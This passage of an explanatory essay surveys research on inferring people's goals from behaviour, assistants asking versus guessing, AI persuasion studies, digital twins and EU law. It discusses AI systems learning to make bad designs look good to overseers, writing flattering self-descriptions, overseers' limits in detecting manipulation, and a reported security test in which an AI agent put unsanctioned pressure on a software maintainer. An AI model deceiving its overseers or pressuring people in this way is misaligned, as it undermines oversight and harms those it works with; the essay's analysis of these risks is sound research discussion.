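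Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of behaviour can settle such a question by itself. They treat a person's behaviour as the product of her goals and a "planner", which is whatever turns those goals into actions, including all her biases. For any set of goals, there is some planner that would produce exactly the behaviour observed. Three explanations fit anyone:

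- She has no goals, and her planner simply produces the actions she takes.
- Her only goal is to do exactly what she does, and she pursues it perfectly.
- Her only goal is to avoid doing what she does, and she always chooses the worst action for that goal.

Watching Ruth in more situations would not help, because each explanation can also account for the new behaviour. Without any assumption about her planner, whatever the assistant does, there is some set of goals that fits her behaviour and makes the assistant's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

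When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The three explanations above are barely longer than a description of the behaviour itself, so they are about as short as any explanation can be. A realistic account would be longer because it must specify each bias and its strength. For instance, one experiment found that the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

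Even if an assistant could rule out the three trivial explanations, it could not use simplicity to determine whether Ruth wants to be fit or unfit. Reversing both her goals and her planner gives the same behaviour and requires only a slightly longer program.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observation must be combined with assumptions about what people want and what counts as a mistake. People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes, which suggests that they share such assumptions. A designer could build some of them into an assistant, such as the assumption that Ruth means it when she complains about never going to the gym. But someone has to choose these assumptions, and people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person.

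The argument about simplicity is also less conclusive than the rest. It depends on the programming language used to measure length, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that realistic explanations are more complex. The argument may also rule out too much. By similar reasoning, simplicity couldn't help physicists separate the laws of nature from the conditions in which the universe began, yet they seem to manage. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Ruth may not have a single consistent set of goals.

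This is a problem for an assistant that acts on Ruth's behalf, but not for someone who only wants to predict what she will do. A gym that knows she will keep paying can plan its budget without knowing why.

### How errors in the model affect inferred goals

In practice, researchers assume a particular way that people plan, then infer the goals that best fit the behaviour. They usually assume that people choose better actions more often and make only random mistakes.

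In one simulation in *Human irrationality* (2021), a person moves across a grid but looks no more than four steps ahead. She walks to a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one further away. An assistant that assumes she can see both will infer that she likes the small reward about as much as the large one. Across the simulations, inference was impaired far more when the assistant wrongly assumed that the person's mistakes were random than when it knew what kind of irrationality she had. An assistant built on a language model that overestimates people's rationality could make the same error.

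No model of a person will be perfect, so it also matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred goals. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that it can. When a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal, her behaviour can differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and still make the error in the inferred goals more than half of the maximum possible. (Error here means the squared distance between the inferred and true values of the numbers that describe her goals.)

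The proof uses a very artificial person, whose behaviour departs from the model only at the exact actions that the assistant happened to observe. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that rule out such cases. Their main condition is that the probabilities of a person's actions change smoothly with her goals. Roughly, if valuing chocolate more has made her less likely to choose vanilla, valuing it even more can't make her choose vanilla again. Under this condition,

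expected error in the goals ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model

The error in the human model is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real and predicted behaviour, and *c* measures how sharply her behaviour distinguishes one set of goals from another. If *c* is 4 and the divergence is 0.1, the expected error is at most 0.05, and halving the divergence would halve that limit.

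This is reassuring if the divergence is small, but it may not be small even when the mistake about someone's psychology is modest. Hong and colleagues give a second formula for people who value the future less than the model assumes. Suppose a person has five possible actions and rewards between −1 and 1. In the model, she values a reward one step later at 90% of an immediate one, but the true figure is 80%. The formula then guarantees only that the divergence is at most 50. A divergence that large could mean that the model gives almost no probability to something she always does, so the guarantee is of no use here.

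The experiments are more encouraging than the formula. Hong and colleagues simulated people moving through three small mazes. Some were shortsighted, and others underestimated the 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction. They also tested biased pilots in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. There, the program had to infer where the pilot was trying to land. In each case, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred goal.

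Ten people played Lunar Lander, and the researchers trained a model to imitate their play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A program then had to infer the landing site from the imitation's behaviour. Its inferences became more accurate as the researchers gradually changed its assumed model of the human from a nearly perfect pilot to the imitation itself. However, the final model was guaranteed to be correct because it was the same one that had produced the behaviour. It also combined all ten players, so the test does not show how well the method would work with a model of one pilot.

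Hong and colleagues also assume that the data are enough to identify the true goals once the model of the human is right. Their result therefore doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour alone can't show which model is right. Hong and colleagues report that Shah's team, in a 2019 study, tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour on several similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

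### Predicting a user's next action

Assistants based on language models can use far more information about one person than these experiments did. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) used four weeks of screenshots from the phones of 20 people, recorded in 2021. A language model turned the screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions. The researchers trained a separate copy of their system, LongNAP, on each person's first two weeks and tested it on the fourth. LongNAP received the last 16 actions, searched its notes on the person's earlier behaviour, and predicted the next eight.

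Another language model scored the similarity between predicted and actual actions from 0 to 1. LongNAP averaged 0.38, compared with 0.27 for Gemini 3.0 Flash given examples of the person's past behaviour. Only 17.1% of LongNAP's predictions scored 0.5 or more, the level at which the main activity is right but details may be wrong. Among its most confident predictions, 25.9% did. Average scores for individuals ranged from 0.30 to 0.46.

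LongNAP learned something about particular people. It outperformed the best rival by 39% when trained on the same person, but by only 13% when trained on others. However, the study lacks a simple baseline, such as predicting that people will do whatever they most often do in the app they are using. That baseline might work well for someone who plays the same game for hours.

Even with a better score, the assistant would still have Ruth's problem. Shaikh and colleagues illustrate their task with someone who keeps snoozing an alarm. A good predictor would expect her to snooze it again, but an assistant that snoozed it for her might make her late for work.

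### When to ask instead of predicting

An assistant can often avoid guessing by asking. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) tested language models in conversations with simulated users and found that the models could generally uncover preferences the users had not stated, though their success varied considerably between tasks.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants ask questions when they should. It gave seven models control of a simulated iPhone belonging to an invented user, along with a record of 3,051 things the user had done. Each of the 130 tasks left out some information. For example, if the user asks for a table at "my usual restaurant" tomorrow, the record shows which restaurant, but only the user knows the time and the number of guests. The models could send the user questions, which another language model answered.

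By default, the models asked very few questions. The researchers then had two of the models look for missing details and ask about them before starting. The table shows percentages, except in the last column.

| Model | Required actions completed | Details in the record right | Details only the user knew right | Tasks entirely right | Messages to the user per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6 | 76.3 | 51.3 | 47.7 | 0.35 |
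| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1 | 74.2 | 41.5 | 39.2 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, asking first | 82.0 | 73.9 | 82.0 | 53.8 | 1.37 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5 | 62.1 | 29.4 | 26.2 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, asking first | 76.6 | 66.0 | 65.0 | 35.4 | 0.84 |

Claude Opus 5 was the best of the seven models at carrying out the required actions, but it got fewer than half of the tasks entirely right. Claude Sonnet 5 got more tasks entirely right than Opus 5 once it had to ask the user first, even though it was no better at using the phone than before. The tasks favoured asking, since 58.5% of them included at least one detail that only the user knew. Real users may also be less patient and less clear in their answers than a simulated one.

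Some of the mistakes resemble those of an overconfident assistant in the off-switch game. In its written reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking the user, then found reasons to guess instead. In other cases, a model failed to recognize that there was a decision to make. For example, when the user wanted a round trip but gave no dates, one assistant accepted the dates the app had already filled in.

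A longer record of the user's behaviour did not solve this problem. Giving Qwen3.8-27B the 50 most relevant past events raised its accuracy on details in the record from 35% to 63%, and giving it the full record brought no further gain. But the model asked only 21.2% of the necessary questions with the full record, down from 33.6% with no record. The models were also less accurate on details when the user's latest instruction went against an old habit or when the habit had recently changed. They asked more than twice as many questions when the user's preferred option was unavailable, so a visible obstacle seems to prompt questions more readily than a missing fact does.

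The off-switch game leaves out the inconvenience of being asked. If interrupting Maria takes 1 point from her, deferring to her is worth 5 − 10e, and the assistant should ask only if she errs less than 30% of the time. If the interruption takes 4 points, even a faultless answer is worth no more than selling at once. In Ning and colleagues' test, asking first made Claude Sonnet 5 send about 113 more messages per 100 tasks and get about 15 more tasks right, or roughly eight messages for each additional success. Fewer than half of the details it asked for were both necessary and new. Eight short questions are worth answering to avoid a wrong non-refundable flight, but are probably too many for choosing a playlist.

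Asking works best for facts about the present occasion, such as how many people are coming to dinner, because the record can't contain them and the user almost certainly knows them. Her answers about her goals are less reliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. If the assistant asks Ruth about her gym membership in January, she may insist that she will start going next week. Asking again in March would mean another interruption and two more monthly fees, but cancelling without asking could lose her a rate that the gym no longer offers.

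## Whether AI systems should model individual people

An AI assistant deciding whether to cancel Ruth's gym membership needs some idea of what she wants, and its designer chooses how detailed that idea should be. The assistant could keep a long record of Ruth's habits, or it could rely only on what people generally want from a gym. A designer could also build AI for tasks that hardly involve people at all, which some researchers think would often be safer.

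### The case for limiting human models

*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, makes this case. Kumar worked at the AI company DeepMind, and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. By human models they mean models of people's preferences, judgements or behaviour, which include models of people in general as well as digital twins.

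Kumar and Garrabrant worry that an AI system is harder to check if it models people. Suppose a system designs a transport network for a new city, and its operators first test it on invented cities. Its designs look sensible, and it gives good arguments for them. If the system knows only about transport, this is fairly good evidence that the designs are good. If it has also learned what its operators approve of, it may have found designs that merely look good to them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to preparing for a test by studying past tests instead of the subject.

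A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of all designs are good and the operators approve 90% of those. If they also approve 20% of the bad designs, an approved design has an 82% chance of being good. If the system has learned to make bad designs convincing, so that the operators approve 80% of them, the chance falls to 53%, barely above the 50% chance for a design nobody has checked.

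A model of one particular judge could have the same effect. In the off-switch game, if an assistant knew exactly how to word the offer so that Maria always approved, asking her would be worth 2 points instead of 6, the same as selling without asking.

Avoiding human models doesn't completely remove the problem. Developers who keep repairing a system until its designs look right may still end up with designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this effect to be weaker, because it occurs only when developers revise the system, while a system with a human model can aim for approval all the time.

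Modeling people could also make bugs more harmful. If a programmer accidentally reverses the goal of a system built to satisfy people, it will pursue what they most dislike, whereas the same mistake in a system built to solve puzzles should do less harm. A system that understands people well can also predict which mistakes its overseers will make, which would help it deceive them. And if it is built to promote what people value, someone could try to control it by threatening those things.

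Two further concerns are more speculative. A detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system that predicts people might develop parts that pursue their own goals. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling makes the second problem only slightly more likely.

They want only more practical research on safe AI without human models, and they don't consider their arguments decisive. They suggest, for example, that an AI system trained in a computer-generated world is less likely to learn about people than one trained on human text and video. Today's language models have already learned from human text, so their designers can no longer avoid human models altogether, but they can still choose how much the system learns about each individual.

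### The case for building them

Kumar and Garrabrant themselves give several reasons why human models are hard to avoid. A transport network serves people, so its designer needs to know something about them. Explicit instructions also tend to leave out things people care about. A system told only to minimise travel time might run trains past bedrooms all night, and without a model of people it would have no reason to check whether residents mind.

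Cooperation and safe deference also require some model of the person, but neither seems to need a detailed personal record. Agents trained with varied partners in the game Overcooked cooperated well with strangers, and an assistant in the off-switch game needs only a rough idea of its user's reliability and the stakes. These examples support using a general model of people that adapts to the individual during the task more strongly than they support storing years of a person's behaviour.

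Oversight may be a better reason to accept human models. In *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), an edited conversation, Rohin Shah of DeepMind argues that how much a system learns about people depends mainly on its task. A system that designs bridges needs to know little about people, even if people train it. But he and Garrabrant agree that the type of feedback matters too. Feedback only on whether a bridge stands up reveals little about the people who give it, but if they also judge how the system reached its design, the system will learn something about how they think.

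Giving up human models could therefore mean giving up this closer oversight. Shah thinks that would be a bad trade, and he doubts there is a plausible route to safe advanced AI with very little human modelling.

Garrabrant is much more pessimistic about oversight. He worries less that a system that models people will suddenly start manipulating them than that overseers won't be able to tell if it does. He suggests that with 20 years of effort, they might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he sees no hope of distinguishing a system that models people to manipulate them from one that does so for legitimate reasons.

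This disagreement is about how good the tools for inspecting AI systems can become, so future research could partly settle it. In the meantime, Shah supports steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Garrabrant thinks that better oversight and avoiding human models both deserve work, but that researchers have neglected the second.

### Whether persuasion needs a personal profile

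If knowledge of a person makes manipulation easier, AI systems should be more persuasive when they have information about the person they are talking to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models and rated a statement about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing the final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

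The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to give the model the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. The second was to train some models on conversations labelled with this information and nine further facts, such as age, gender and party. The third was to use the same information in a reward model, a second model that predicted how much each possible reply would change the participant's opinion and selected the one with the largest predicted effect.

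The table compares the average effect of personalisation with the effects of other changes.

| Change | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 |
| Training with ten times the computing power (estimate) | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Selecting replies with a reward model (Llama models) | 2.32 |
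| Having a conversation instead of sending a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The typical conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, and personalisation added only about a twentieth of that. No method of personalisation added more than one point in any experiment.

Knowing the individual may still be useful. Even without a profile, the models could read what participants wrote and respond to it, which may partly explain why conversations worked better than fixed messages. The conversations also contained more text, and the experiments can't separate the two explanations. The models may also have used the profiles badly, as they did when acting as digital twins. A system with a much more accurate model of the person might gain more.

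The reward model provides some support for Kumar and Garrabrant. It was a human model, since it had learned from 56,283 conversations which replies change people's minds. It helped a small Llama model that anyone can download become about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But this required only a model of people in general, not of specific individuals.

Selecting replies for their effect on opinions also made the Llama models' claims slightly less accurate. Accuracy fell much more when researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, to 62% of its claims from 78% under other instructions. This resembles the transport example, in which a system learns to satisfy its judges instead of doing the task well. But false claims may be a by-product of saying more, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

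### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint June 2026, since revised) compared AI systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human persuaders. Participants didn't know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions on British policy issues, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

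| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| The top tenth in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers later let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This did not significantly improve their results, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

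The AI normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it no longer did better than the coached debaters, and it made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion.

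Having to write less presumably didn't change the AI's ability to read people, so its usual lead over debaters probably doesn't come from reading people better than they do. The evidence isn't conclusive, because shorter messages also leave less room to use that ability. But all the systems had instructions to persuade by providing information, whoever they were talking to, and this was enough to beat the experts.

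In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When participants made a new donation decision after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on it. The participants had agreed to talk to a stranger for money, so the results might differ for people who hadn't or who knew the persuader.

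AI systems, then, can influence people through political arguments without an accurate model of each person. Such a model should matter more when the best approach differs from person to person. For example, a seller can't learn the most that Tom would pay for a bicycle from facts about bicycles alone. But a seller who knew his limit would still have to use that information well, which the AI car sellers in the Salesforce experiment failed to do.

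In all these experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade people. According to SC Media's *AI agents caught using social engineering in UK security tests*, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an AI agent had unsuccessfully put unsanctioned pressure on a software maintainer during a test.

### Consent, correction and uncertainty

Kumar and Garrabrant suggest deciding early whether to use human models, because a system should model people either very well or not at all. Shah prefers to think of human modelling as a scale. He thinks designers can look for a compromise by restricting what a system learns about a person and how it uses that information.

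One option is to require consent. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* argues that people should have enforceable rights over the data that make up their digital identity. They could refuse access, authorise particular uses and share in the value. If a company created an AI replica of someone, the replica would belong to that person.

Requiring a person's consent works well for an assistant. Ruth could let hers read her calendar but not her medical records. Consent works less well in negotiation, because Tom has no reason to let Maria's system estimate the most he would pay, and sellers have always made such guesses. A narrower rule could let the system learn from Tom's offers and messages but not from data about his debts or his earlier purchases elsewhere. Neither rule would do much to limit persuasion that relies on a model of people in general.

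Designers could also show people the system's model of them and let them correct it. The travel assistant that mistook a longer flight for an error could have shown its user its assumption that she cared only about price and speed. She could then have told it about her sister. Such corrections would be especially useful when the model leaves out something important, which was the more harmful mistake in Milli and colleagues' simulations.

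However, Kumar and Garrabrant's concern about checking applies here too. If a designer rewards an assistant whenever users approve its description of them, the assistant may learn to write flattering descriptions. These descriptions may also leave out information that affects the assistant's predictions.

Correction also depends on the person wanting the model to be accurate. Ruth usually benefits if her assistant understands her, although she may be wrong about her own plans. Tom, though, would benefit from falsely correcting his limit to €210, so a negotiating system can't treat his corrections as reliable. It could still show its model of him to Maria, who may know from talking to him that he is keener than the system estimates.

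Reporting uncertainty would help in both cases, especially if the system also gave the baseline. Suppose an assistant predicts a 70% chance that Ruth would want to renew her membership. If 68% of all members renew, the prediction reflects almost nothing specific to Ruth, and the assistant should probably ask her. If only 20% renew, the prediction depends heavily on her record, and she may want to see the reasons for it. These percentages are useful only if the system is well calibrated, which is hard to check for rare decisions.

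### The objection to calling them twins

A system's name can also encourage overconfidence. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) argues that "digital twin" is a misleading name for language models that imitate people. Engineers use the term for computer models that precisely mirror a physical system, so it makes an imitation of a person sound more scientific than it is.

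Annoni and colleagues consider three interpretations of the metaphor. Roughly, the behaviourist interpretation requires the system to behave like the person, the representational one requires it to represent what makes her who she is, and the phenomenal one requires it to share her experience. They conclude that current systems meet none of these conditions. They are particularly concerned about grieving families who talk to imitations of dead relatives, and about systems that predict which treatment a patient would want.

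The second example shows why the word "twin" matters. If a hospital tells a family that their mother's digital twin would refuse surgery, the family may hear this as her own decision. They might respond differently if told that a program that is right about 70% of the time predicts she would refuse.

Researchers can reply that they use the term "twin" more narrowly. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) define a twin only by its task of answering new questions, and they accept that no twin fully captures anyone. This definition lets researchers measure how well a twin works. But a patient's family won't have read it, so the reply is much stronger for research papers than for products.

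*From AI SIM to AI twinning* (2026), a commentary in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, discusses an alternative name, "AI Simulation of an Individual Mind", and places such systems on a spectrum from imitation through simulation and emulation to replication. The spectrum makes it easier to describe an imperfect copy, although "simulation of a mind" might still suggest more than a program that predicts survey answers.

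### Commercial use and European law

Companies have strong reasons to build models of individual people. Market researchers want quick answers from simulated customers, especially from groups that are hard to survey, such as senior managers. Simile, which three members of Park's team founded, raised $100 million in February 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Kinzinger and Hartmann cite.

Many companies may already have the data to build digital twins of their customers. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey, which they treat as similar to the records that companies collect through loyalty schemes and repeated customer surveys. The twins' best correlation with people's real answers was 0.59, far above the mega-study's 0.2, perhaps because the new questions were closer to the data used to build the twins. Customers who joined a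 loyalty scheme for the discounts may not expect the shop to simulate them. The shop can use the twins to estimate which shampoo customers prefer and how much more they would pay for it.

Building such a twin would normally count as profiling under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict her behaviour, preferences or economic situation. The law doesn't ban profiling in general, but it gives people the right to object to profiling for direct marketing and restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. Companies can still make such decisions in some cases, for instance if the person explicitly consents.

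The GDPR also requires companies to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose. Kinzinger and Hartmann's twins improved as they received more information, so a company could argue that it needs all the data it has to make a twin accurate. But the most informative three-quarters of the questions provided most of the benefit, so the company might have difficulty justifying the rest.

The EU's AI Act separately bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only if they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that distort behaviour in similarly harmful ways by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

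A chatbot that deceives people into a ruinous investment might meet these demanding conditions, but one that openly argues for a policy with dozens of mostly accurate claims probably would not, even if it persuades people better than a champion debater. The rules on profiling would not cover the second chatbot either, because it can give everyone the same claims without building a profile of anyone.
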